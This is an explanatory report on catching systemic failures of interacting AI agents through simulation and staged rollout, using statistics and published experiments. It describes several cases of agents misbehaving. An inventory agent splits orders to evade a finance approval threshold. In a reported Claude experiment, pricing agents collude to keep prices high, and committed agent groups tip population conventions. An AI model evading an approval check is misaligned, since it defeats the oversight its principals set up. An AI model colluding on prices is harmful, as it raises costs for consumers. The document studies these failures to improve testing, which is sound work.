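# Simulation and staged rollout as ways to catch systemic failures of AI agents

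## What a systemic agent failure is, and the ways to test for one

An AI agent is software that acts towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Most agents today combine a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, with software that turns its output into actions such as opening a web page or paying a bill. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats the process. A systemic failure occurs when a whole population of agents, or the market they act in, fails because the agents interact or fail together, and not because of one faulty agent alone. Testers can look for such failures by simulating the population, or by releasing the agents into real use in stages and monitoring the results.

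*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a retail energy market with a few main sellers and many agents that shop for consumers. One seller's small price cut can set off a mass switch. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose sellers A, B and C serve 100,000 households each, and each can take on 20,000 more before it has to buy extra power at a higher price. Every agent follows the same sensible instruction to check prices each morning and switch if another seller is cheaper. Seller A then cuts its price by a dollar a month. If 1% of households use an agent, 2,000 customers leave B and C for A, as they should under price competition. If 80% do, 160,000 customers switch to A on the same morning, eight times as many as it can supply without buying extra power. A raises its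 price to cover that power, and the next morning all 240,000 households with agents leave for whichever rival is now cheapest, which then has to buy extra power too.

No agent in this story has a fault. Each did what its user wanted and would pass a test on its own. With these figures, the trouble starts once more than 10% of households use agents, because 10% of the 200,000 customers at B and C would exactly fill A's spare room. By contrast, an agent that misreads a tariff and signs its user up to the more expensive plan harms that user however many other agents are in use. Testing that agent can find the fault, and repairing it removes the harm.

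In an earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". They reason that an agent's decisions depend on its history, meaning the messages it has received, the changes in its surroundings and its own earlier actions. The number of possible histories multiplies with each added agent, and nobody can check them all one prompt at a time.

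It is harder to say how realistic the energy case is. Automated feedback has already occurred in markets. The 2026 report cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when algorithmic trading contributed to a temporary loss of roughly $1 trillion in the value of US shares. The firms consulted for the report in mid-2026 were rarely connecting agents to each other on purpose, but that is only mildly reassuring, because the energy agents affect each other through prices without ever exchanging a message.

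### Five kinds of failure

Test methods differ in which failures they can reveal, so it helps to sort failures by the conditions needed to produce them. The five labels below are working terms coined here. Neither Gradient Institute report sorts failures this way.

A *shared defect* is a fault present in every copy of an agent, so testing even one copy can reveal it. The 2025 report describes a hypothetical fraud-detection system with five specialised agents adapted from the same underlying model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. Testing a single agent with a message that used this phrasing would have exposed the fault, but a tester would have had to think of such a message.

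A *density-dependent failure* appears only when enough of the population runs the new agent. The energy market is one example, and the 2026 report describes a smaller one, in which an organisation gives its agents a fixed daily allowance of calls to a paid online service. One agent that calls freely does no damage, but a full team of them uses up the allowance well before it resets. Every agent's work then stalls, including that of any agents that called sparingly.

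A *rare-trigger failure* needs an unusual outside event, such as a power cut or a market crash. In an example from the 2025 report, two agents help manage a large blackout. One monitors the grid and reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail but cannot yet carry a full load. The other, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power as normal. Thousands of appliances come on together and the substation fails again. Without a blackout, the two agents might use the word differently for years without causing any harm.

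A *slow-building failure* develops over weeks or months as agents interact. Suppose several retailers each give a pricing agent the goal of maximising profit margin. Over many price changes, each agent learns that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level, even though the agents never communicate. A trial that ended after the first few price changes would have shown ordinary competition.

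An *adaptive failure* happens when people or other agents change their behaviour in response to the new agent. The 2025 report describes a retailer with one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the cash tied up in inventory. When the second agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999, and the retailer loses its bulk discounts. A test of the stock agent alone would never have produced the split orders, because there would have been no approval rule to get around.

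These cases are hypothetical, and the kinds overlap. The energy market case is density-dependent, but it is also adaptive, because the hopping from seller to seller also needs the sellers to react. If a sudden jump in wholesale prices set it off, it would be rare-trigger as well. It is probably more useful for a developer to ask what conditions a test would have to recreate for a failure to appear than to ask which single kind the failure belongs to.

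### The methods, in order of contact with the world

The table runs from methods that affect nothing outside the test to full release. The order is rough, since a test in a regulatory sandbox, for instance, may involve fewer people than a large commercial pilot.

| Method | Do the agents' actions change the world they observe? | Who bears the harm if it goes wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Yes, but the world is artificial and reacts as its builders specified | Nobody outside the test |
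| Replay of recorded inputs | No, the record is fixed | Nobody outside the test |
| Shadow run | No, the operator does not act on the outputs | Nobody, provided that the copy shares nothing with the live system |
| Canary release | Yes, on a small scale | The users who get the new version, and whoever deals with them |
| Pilot | Yes, within limits on users, place, tasks or money | The pilot's users and the people they deal with |
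| Regulatory sandbox | Yes, within limits agreed with a regulator | The firm's test customers and the people they deal with |
| Full release with monitoring | Yes, without a limit on scale | Anyone in the market, including people who never used an agent |

In a *simulation*, the agents, or models of them, run in an artificial environment where their actions have no outside effect. Reid and colleagues call simulation the "workhorse" of testing before deployment in their 2025 report. The energy case suggests that simulation is useful because a tester can put a whole population of new agents together and see how they react to each other, without risk to anyone. The tester can add agents until the group's behaviour changes abruptly, cut a communication channel, or introduce a malfunctioning agent. Each set-up needs many runs, because agents built on language models can act differently under identical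 conditions.

A simulation is weakest where the tester had to make things up. Somebody has to write the energy sellers, and if the simulated seller A never raises its price, no number of runs will produce the hopping. A firm usually cannot get its rivals' agents to test with, a problem Reid and colleagues call the "joint evaluation gap" in the 2026 report. Their fallback is to test against a range of plausible stand-ins, which they consider less valid than a joint test with the real counterparties.

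*Replay* feeds a new agent inputs recorded earlier, such as last month's prices and customer requests. In a *shadow run*, the new system receives a copy of each live input as it arrives, and the operator records its outputs without acting on them. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guide to running large online services, describes this practice for ordinary software and calls it "traffic teeing". The inputs are real, unlike those in most simulations. But the shadow copy and the live system can still affect each other. If they share a cache, a store of recently used answers, the duplicate requests cause more answers to be in the cache than there normally would be, which distorts measurements of speed.

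The methods from the canary release downwards can all form part of a *staged rollout*, which means releasing a system to a growing share of real use and deciding at each step whether to continue, stop or withdraw it. A *canary release* is a short, partial release in which the operator compares the new version's measurements with those of a control group that still runs the old version. Google gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail, and the operator can order a *rollback*, a return to the previous version, before the fault reaches the other 95%.

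Rollback is a weaker remedy for agents than for most software because it restores the old program but does not undo what the new one has already done. According to the 2026 report, once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation, its owner cannot reverse it alone. For example, if an agent has signed a household up to a twelve-month energy contract, rolling back the agent does not cancel the contract.

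The comparison with the control group can also mislead because of *interference*, which means that the treated group in a live test affects the control group. In Google's example, a client sends two requests in a row. The canary answers the first, that answer changes the client's second request, and the second request goes to the control. Markets make this worse. If a canary release is large enough to push up seller A's price, A's other customers pay the higher price as well, so the two groups look alike even though both are worse off. Google advises checking results against absolute standards as well as comparing the groups.

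A *pilot* is a real deployment limited by users, place, tasks or money, usually with extra supervision. The supervision protects people but also distorts the result, because staff who step in to sort out a misunderstanding between two agents may hide a problem that returns when the staff leave. The 2025 report mentions this risk in a footnote. A *regulatory sandbox* is a scheme in which a regulator lets chosen firms test a product under supervision and within agreed limits. Engineers also call a sealed-off technical environment a sandbox, and Reid and colleagues use the word in this sense for the "sandboxed testing" that comes between simple simulations and pilots in their 2025 sequence of stages.

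Full release with monitoring removes the limits and relies on noticing trouble early. It is the only live method certain to reach the density the market will actually have, but by then the harm is no longer contained. Trouble is also hard to notice, because each company that supplies energy agents would see its own customers saving a dollar, and none would see the stampede unless somebody pooled the data across companies.

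### Why replay and shadow runs cannot show reactions

Suppose the operator of the energy agents records a week of prices and replays it to them. On Monday seller A cuts its price, and all the agents choose A. A is still cheap in Tuesday's record, because only a few customers had actually moved when the prices were recorded. The agents stay with A, and the replay ends with the switching households a dollar better off. The record doesn't include the price rise that would have started the hopping, because nothing that happened that week caused it.

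A shadow run stops being reliable at the same point. Its prices are live, but they respond to the customers who actually switched, not to the shadow agents' choices, which the operator did not carry out. Each agent's first decision is sound evidence of what it would do in that situation. From the second decision on, the agent is responding to conditions that its earlier decisions could not affect.

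Shadow tests don't carry out a system's actions, which is a bigger limitation for agents than for a program that sorts photographs. The program produces one output for each input, but an agent works in a loop, where each step can depend on the response to the previous one. If a shadow agent asks a seller a question, it gets no reply because the question was never sent. The operator can then stop the test or make up a reply, and making up replies turns the test into a simulation.

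Both methods still have some use against systemic failures. They can expose a shared defect if the inputs include something that triggers it. A shadow run across enough households would also show 160,000 identical choices on one morning. But neither method can show how the seller would respond, or how a rival would behave after a month of dealing with the new agents. They therefore can't detect adaptive failures, and they reveal density-dependent ones only as a warning sign that someone has to interpret.

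Choosing between simulation and staged rollout, or using both, depends on evidence about which failures each method catches, how much money, delay and harm to the people exposed it involves, and whether the two methods miss the same failures. For example, the energy agents would pass a simulation that wrongly assumes sellers never change their prices. They would also pass a canary release to 1% of households, because too few people would be taking part for the failure to appear. A developer who ran both tests would see two passes, and the failure would still occur at full release.

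## What a simulation and a partial rollout can detect in principle

Before running a test, a developer can estimate what it can reveal. The estimate needs only a few quantities, such as the number of trials, the share of the population that runs the new agent, how far one failure spreads and how long the test lasts. The numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

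### What a clean test shows

Suppose an agent fails each trial independently with the same unknown probability q. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − q)ⁿ. After seeing such a run, testers usually take as the upper limit for q the value that would produce it only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

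*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact bound for small medical trials. In its example, up to 31% of patients on initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin suffer irreversible hearing loss, and researchers want to test an added treatment that might prevent it. If seven patients receive the treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. That is a weak conclusion, since the same result could easily occur if the true rate were one in four. Carter and Woolson warn against inferring from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

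The bound looks tighter for software, where trials are easy to run, but software is also used much more often. If a population of agents has 10 million interactions a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 still means almost 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a failure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast the risk of rare harmful answers after a language model's release. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if its first answer was harmless. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rises as the set of queries grows, and extend the trend to the number of queries expected after release. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were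 within a factor of ten of the true value.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This is reasonable for a chatbot whose users stay much the same, but doubtful for interacting agents, because they supply part of each other's input, and that input changes as more agents come into use.

### Why interacting agents are not independent trials

Suppose the 3,000 clean trials came from 30 simulated days with 100 copies of an agent in each. If the copies always succeed or fail together on a given day, the tester has seen only 30 independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10% instead of 0.1%.

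Most cases lie between these extremes. If the results of N agents have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their average has the same variance as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent results. This number approaches 1/ρ as N grows. With ρ = 0.7, 100 copies count as about 1.4 independent agents, so 30 days give about 43 independent results and a bound of about 7%. This bound is only a rough guide, because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the probability of a run without failures.

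A correlation of 0.7 is plausible. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents bet on the answers to questions in a simulated market. The errors of agents that used the same model had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was no more accurate with 40 agents than with five. For agents that used different models, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. The evidence is fairly narrow, since the agents used small models and answered two-choice questions about common misconceptions.

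Larger models from different developers also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

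*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such figures depend on what one counts as independence. Even unrelated models will agree more than chance predicts if they both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. This objection matters more for deciding whether a mix of models would make a market safer than for counting trials. If hard days make every agent fail, then testing 100 agents on an easy day reveals little about how they will perform on a hard one, whatever the reason for the correlation. A tester looking for a shared defect therefore learns more from giving one copy 3,000 different requests than from giving 3,000 copies the same request.

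The rule of three also assumes a constant failure rate, even after correcting for correlation. In a density-dependent failure, the rate rises with the share of the population that runs the new agent. A release to 1% of users with no observed failures therefore bounds the failure rate only at 1% adoption, and the rate at full adoption could be far higher.

### Failures that need two new agents

Some failures occur only when both sides of an interaction use the new agent. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent might each wait for the other to confirm an order, even though either would have worked with a person or an older program. If a share p of the population uses the new agent and interactions pair people at random, the fraction of interactions that can produce the failure is p².

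Now suppose there are 10 million interactions a day and one failure for every 100,000 pairings of new agent with new agent.

| Share running the new agent | Pairings of two new agents per day | Average time to one failure | Time for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 100 days | 300 days |
| 5% | 25,000 | 4 days | 12 days |
| 25% | 625,000 | About 4 hours | About 12 hours |
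| 100% | 10 million | About 14 minutes | About 43 minutes |

The last column is three times the one before it, again by the rule of three. A two-week release to 1% of the population would miss this failure 87% of the time, even though it would occur 100 times a day at full release. If a fault needed only one new agent in the interaction and were equally common at full release, the 1% release would produce about two cases a day. Small releases are therefore much better at finding faults in individual agents than faults in how agents interact.

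Real pairings are rarely random. Where buyers' agents deal only with sellers' agents, the fraction of pairings in which both sides use the new agent is the share of buyers who have it multiplied by the share of sellers who have it. An operator who gave the new agent to every seller and 5% of buyers would have 20 times as many of these informative pairings as one who gave it to 5% of each. Johari, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, analyse an experiment with the same structure for rental and freelance platforms. A change to the platform takes effect only when a treated customer considers a treated listing. With half the customers and half the listings treated, the change applies to a quarter of encounters.

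### Failures that set off other failures

An agent that fails may pass on a bad message or a wrong price that makes other agents fail. Suppose one failure would cause R others if everybody ran the new agent, and that the old version is immune. At share p, only a fraction p of those who receive the bad output can fail, so one failure causes pR others on average. Each of those causes pR more, and the average size of the whole cascade, including the failure that started it, is

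1 + pR + (pR)² + (pR)³ + … = 1/(1 − pR), as long as pR is below 1.

With R = 3, the average cascade contains 1.03 failures when the share p is 1%, 1.18 at 5% and 4 at 25%. The calculated average is no longer finite once p reaches one third. At 50%, each failure causes 1.5 others on average, and a cascade can spread through the population.

Epidemiologists use the same mathematics for diseases that spread only weakly between people. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the mean outbreak size as 1/(1 − R₀), where R₀ is the number of people one case infects in a population without immunity. *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* notes that short chains of infection also occur where a vaccine is available. Early in a rollout, people still using the old version act like vaccinated people, because a cascade stops when it reaches them. This protection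 shrinks at each later stage as more people move to the new version.

Many cascades die out by chance even above the threshold. A chain that starts with one case and has a reproduction number of 1.5 has a 1/1.5, or two in three, chance of dying out under the formula in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, although the exact figure depends on how unevenly cases spread. A developer who saw two isolated failures at a share of 50% could not rule out a large cascade, because there would be a 44% chance of that result even if one were possible.

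Growth in the average cascade size between stages is a better warning than the number of failures. If the average size is M when a share p of the population has the new agent, then pR = 1 − 1/M. An average of 1.18 at a share of 5% therefore gives pR of about 0.15 and R of about 3, which puts the threshold, where pR = 1, near a share of one third. The developer can check this forecast at the next stages, where the average should be about 1.43 at 10% and 2.5 at 20%. If the measurements match, the release should stop well before a third of the population has the new agent.

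Disease researchers make this kind of inference from real outbreaks. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* derives how often transmission chains of each size should occur for a given R₀, which lets researchers estimate R₀ from the chains they observe. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* applied this approach and adjusted for clusters that may still have been growing when the data ended. A canary release would need the same adjustment, because a cascade that takes a day to unfold will look small in a release that lasts an hour.

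Detecting this warning takes a fair number of failures, because at a share of 5%, 20 initial failures would lead to only three or four more. It also takes logs that record which failure led to which. Without them, a shared cause such as a network fault can look like a cascade. The calculation assumes that a single exposure is enough to make an agent fail. If agents fail only after a resource runs out, cascade sizes may not change before the threshold. In the energy market from the previous section, nothing goes wrong until 10% of households use agents, because seller A has spare capacity until then. The useful warning there is the load on A, because at a share of 5%, 10,000 households move on the same morning and already use half of that capacity.

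The location of the new agents also affects what a partial rollout can detect. Suppose a developer gives the new agent to 5% of a population and R = 3. If the users are scattered, each failure causes 0.15 others. If they make up the whole of one town and 60% of their interactions are with each other, each failure causes 1.8 others, and a cascade can spread through the town. If only 30% of their interactions are local, each failure causes 0.9 others and the average cascade contains 10 failures, compared with 1.18 in the scattered release. Clustering also helps detect failures that need two new agents. A closed cluster with 5% of the population has 500,000 informative pairings a day, against 25,000 for a scattered release of the same size.

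A pilot concentrated in one town is therefore more informative, but for the same reason it is more dangerous to the residents. If a failure spreads, they cannot turn to neighbours whose systems still work. The town may also differ from the places where the agent will be deployed next.

### Rare triggers and slow build-up

An event that occurs on average once every two years, at no particular time of year, has a 5.6% chance of occurring during a six-week pilot. Six weeks is 5.75% of two years, so the expected number of events is 0.0575 and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.0575). A pilot would have to last about 17 months for an even chance of including the event, and six years for a 95% chance.

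Adding users does not change this if the event affects everybody at once, as a market crash does, but it can help if the event is local. Suppose blackouts hit each town about once every two years, independently of other towns. A six-week pilot spread over 20 towns would have about a 68% chance of including at least one blackout. Spreading the pilot out conflicts with the advice to concentrate agents in a single cluster. A release to several whole towns in different regions would serve both purposes, though it would expose more people.

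Some triggers come at predictable times, so the developer can schedule a test to include them. Google advises engineers to consider the time of day in a canary release, because performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. An energy agent tested between April and June will not have operated during a winter peak. The developer could run the pilot in January instead, but no choice of dates will reliably include an unpredictable event.

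A partial rollout must last long enough for slow-building failures to appear, however many users it includes. If pricing agents take ten weeks to settle on high prices, a six-week pilot ends too early even with a million customers. Ordinary software practice often favors shorter tests. Google's guidance explains that a team releasing a new version every day cannot run each canary for a week. It also says that a canary for a system that processes long jobs should last at least as long as one job. Read literally, this would require a year-long canary for an agent that signs twelve-month energy contracts.

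### Comparing groups that share a market

Even without a dramatic failure, a developer may want to know whether the new agent makes people better or worse off. Comparing the canary group with the control group does not reliably show this when both groups buy in the same market.

Suppose an energy agent saves its user $1 a month at any given set of prices, but prices rise with the share of households that have agents, adding up to $3 to every household's monthly bill at full adoption. In a 5% release, the price rise adds 15 cents to each bill. Households with agents pay 85 cents less than before and the others pay 15 cents more, so comparing the two groups shows a saving of $1. At full release, every household is $2 worse off. Measuring more households at the same 5% share would make the $1 estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the $2 loss.

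Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, explain the error with an example from labour economics. In a small trial, researchers give some school leavers a subsidy to attend college and compare their enrolment with that of others. Too few people take part to change the wage advantage of a degree. A national subsidy would produce more graduates and probably reduce that advantage, making college less attractive. The trial therefore overstates the effect of the national policy. Wager and Xu cite an earlier analysis in which ignoring the change in wages would make estimates wrong by a factor of about ten.

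Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, distinguish a treatment's direct effect from its indirect effect. The direct effect is what the treatment does to a person while market prices stay fixed. The indirect effect is what happens to people because their combined behaviour changes prices. In a large market, a standard randomised trial correctly estimates the direct effect but not the indirect effect. In the energy example, the $1 saving is the direct effect and the $3 price rise is the indirect effect.

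Errors in real marketplaces have been smaller than this but still large. Johari and colleagues cite an auction experiment in which interference made the estimate wrong by a factor of two, and an experiment on rental listings in which the bias was almost a third of the effect. In their model, the error depends on the balance of supply and demand. A comparison between customers is sound when rooms are plentiful, because one customer's booking doesn't prevent another's. When rooms are scarce, treated customers who book more leave fewer rooms for the control group, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

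One remedy is to randomise whole clusters, such as towns, so that everyone in a cluster gets the same version. Price changes and cascades then stay inside the group that caused them, and the new agent reaches full density in the treated towns. This works only if the towns are separate markets. Munro and colleagues point out that a well-connected marketplace may not divide well into clusters. A national energy market would be an example. Randomising by cluster also shrinks the sample. In Wager and Xu's illustration, a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has a sample of 100 if it randomises by country.

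Another remedy is a switchback test, which turns the new version on and off for the whole market in alternating periods. Google warns that a single before-and-after comparison is risky because usage also changes for other reasons, such as between business days and weekends. Alternating many times, preferably in random order, makes it less likely that such changes line up with the new version. But effects can carry over from one period to the next, as when a household that switched supplier while the new agent was on stays with that supplier after it goes off. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer periods to compare. A switchback also gives up most of the protection of a partial release, because everybody in the market is exposed while the new version is on.

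Johari and colleagues note that both designs make estimates considerably less precise. According to *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021), such designs can also be hard to build, and poor implementation can bring bias back. Many platforms therefore still randomise individual customers or listings.

Experimenters can look for interference directly by randomising both buyers and sellers. The buyer–seller pairs that do not get the change then fall into three groups: those with only the buyer treated, those with only the seller treated, and those with neither treated. *Multiple Randomization Designs* (2024) notes that randomisation may make these groups comparable at the start, but that their outcomes can differ if effects spill over. A difference between the groups is therefore evidence of interference. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) cites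 a recent proof that such designs can measure spillovers that one-sided experiments cannot identify.

Wager and Xu propose that a platform randomly pay each supplier slightly more or slightly less than the standard rate and measure how each one responds. The increases and decreases cancel out, so total supply hardly moves. The platform then uses the individual responses and a mathematical model of the market to estimate what would happen if everybody's pay changed. Munro and colleagues similarly use small random price changes to estimate the indirect effect that a standard trial leaves out.

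These methods are far less disruptive than a switchback, but they require stronger assumptions. The developer has to know that people affect each other only through prices or a similar summary, such as total capacity. The methods also estimate only the effect of small changes near current conditions. In the energy market, prices stay flat until 10% of households have agents, so an estimate of the slope at 5% would not predict how prices change after that point.

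### Setting the share to 100% in simulation

A simulation avoids most of these limits because the tester chooses the conditions. Setting p = 1 makes both agents in every pairing new. The tester needs 300,000 such pairings for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 pairings, and can simulate them instead of waiting 12 days for a 5% release to produce them or 300 days for a 1% release. The tester can also start each run with a blackout, or simulate a year of price changes in however long the computers take. The tester can run the whole market twice, once with each version, so the control group doesn't have to share a market with the new agents.

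Reid and colleagues consider forced events and hostile tests better suited to finding rare failures than many repetitions under normal conditions. Forcing an event shows how often the agents fail when that event happens, but not how often the event happens. If 40% of simulated blackouts lead to a failure, the developer still needs records of real blackouts to estimate the yearly risk. The tester also has to think of the event. A live pilot can run into a trigger that nobody imagined, although the chance of this in any six weeks may be small.

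A pass in simulation applies only to the mechanisms and responses that the simulation includes. If simulated energy sellers never raise their prices, a million clean runs would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in a million, but that bound would not apply to real sellers, who might raise theirs. More runs reduce the uncertainty from chance, but not the uncertainty about whether the model is right.

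Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for this second uncertainty by multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for more complex settings. When a simulation shows no failures, it would make more sense to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. After 3,000 independent runs without a failure, a factor of ten would raise the bound from 0.1% to 1%. However, the choice of ten is a judgement, and no factor is large enough to cover a response that the simulation leaves out.

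Reid and colleagues note that adding detail to a simulation may make it look more like a realistic market in general but harder to match to the particular market where the agents will operate. They also warn that a small change to an agent's instructions or tools can alter the group's behaviour, so the developer is in effect testing a different agent. Google describes a related weakness in testing ordinary software with artificial traffic. The traffic can exercise most of the code, but it poorly covers the many states a system can reach as stored data and earlier requests accumulate.

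A failure in simulation needs checking because it may come from an unrealistic rule in the artificial market, whereas a failure in a live release is real even if its cause is unclear. The two methods therefore tend to make different errors, as the table shows for each of the five kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | Simulation | Staged rollout, before full release |
|---|---|---|
| Shared defect | Good, if the test inputs include one that sets it off. One copy is enough, but somebody has to think of the input. | Good, unless the fault is very rare. Real users supply inputs that testers did not think of, and the number of failures grows in line with the number of users. |
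| Density-dependent | Good, if the simulated market contains the limits and reactions that cause the failure. The tester can set the share to 100%. | Poor at small shares, because pairings of new agents grow with p² and cascades stay short while pR is well below 1. Concentrated pilots and measurements of cascade size or load improve the odds. |
| Rare-trigger | Good for events that the tester thinks of and can force. It cannot reveal the effect of an event that nobody included. | Poor. A six-week pilot has about a 6% chance of including an event that occurs once in two years, and more users help only if the event is local. |
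| Slow-building | Fair. The tester can run months of interaction quickly, but the result depends on whether the simulated agents and customers learn as real ones would. | Poor in a short canary release. Fair in a pilot that lasts longer than the build-up and includes enough of the agents that have to interact. |
| Adaptive | Poor for responses that the builders did not anticipate. Fair where the real agents take part and can respond to each other freely. | Fair. The responses are real, but people and rival firms need time to react, and may ignore a release that is too small to affect them. |

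## Experiments with simulated populations of agents

If the estimates in the previous section are right, simulation should be most useful for finding failures that happen only when many new agents run at once. Researchers have now simulated enough populations of AI agents to check this. Several of the failures they found do happen only in groups. Others are faults that a careful tester could have found in a single agent, and for these, simulating a population mainly shows how much damage the fault could do.

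### Shopping agents in an artificial market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study agents as buyers and sellers. Each customer has an agent that shops for them, and each business has an agent that replies on its behalf. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller one has 33 customers and 99 businesses. For example, a customer might want a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, writes to some of the restaurants, receives offers and pays for one. A second set of experiments uses contractors instead of restaurants. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, and ran each set-up five times.

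Because the researchers invented the market, they could calculate the best possible result. They set the value of a meal at twice its average price. If the average is $12, a customer who pays $10 gains $14 when the meal and restaurant have everything on the list, and loses $10 otherwise. The researchers compared the sum of these gains and losses with what customers would gain if each got the cheapest suitable offer. This comparison isn't possible in a live release, because nobody knows what each order was worth to the customer or which better offers the agents missed.

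GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers when given the three best matches for each request. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and even worse when the lists of results were longer. Lengthening the list from three businesses to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

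The agents also tended to take the first offer they received. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues reported that answering first gave a ten- to thirty-fold advantage, although the advantage was only about 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

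Accepting the first offer is a defect that the agents share. A tester could find it by giving one shopping agent three offers, and a canary release could reveal it if the operator logged the offers the agents ignored. The systemic harm would come later. Once businesses noticed that faster replies won more orders, they would have reason to spend money on speed instead of lower prices or better food. Bansal and colleagues predict this adaptive failure, but their simulation could not produce it because the simulated businesses did not learn from past sales.

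### Preferences that appear only in a group

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) shows a clearer group effect. Twenty-four copies of one model met repeatedly in random pairs, and each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. Every population settled on a single letter, including larger ones of up to 200 agents.

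The researchers then checked whether single agents already preferred the winning letter. Llama 3.1, asked 10,000 times to choose between Q and M with an empty memory, chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet populations of the same model favoured M because of how agents responded to failed meetings. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q next only 45% of the time. By the third meeting, agents chose M about 56% of the time. Later meetings increased this lead because agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched.

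A tester could find these lopsided responses by giving one agent made-up histories, but would still need the population, or a good mathematical model of it, to learn which histories occur often enough to matter. Agreeing on a letter is harmless, but the same process could lead a population of agents to settle on one meaning of "stable" during a blackout, and testing each agent alone would not indicate which meaning they would choose.

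In a second experiment, Ashery and colleagues let a population agree on one letter and then added agents that always chose the other. Once these stubborn agents made up a large enough share, everyone else switched to their letter. This failure is density-dependent, and below the threshold the others did not switch, so a small release of such agents would have looked safe. The threshold ranged from 2% with one model (a single agent in a population of 48) to 67% with another. With Llama 3.1, the population abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents.

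*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to eight competing words and four other models. In populations using a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could move everyone from one word to another, but the reverse move took more than 63%. Some groups too small to move the population directly to their chosen word could do so by first moving it to a third word. Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word reduced the total commitment needed. Even so, a tester who tries only the direct attack could conclude that a population is safer than it is. A pilot would be unlikely to reveal the indirect route, because someone would have to attack the pilot's users in the right order.

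### Pricing agents that stop competing

Before language models came into wide use, economists had found that simple programs could learn by trial and error to keep prices high in simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed pricing agents built on language models in simulated markets with a few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above competitive levels, without instructions to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high the prices went. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices.

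Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar game with three to eight agents built on the company's Claude models. All the sellers pay the same wholesale price, and each agent's goal is to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of this game, sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private message channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list.

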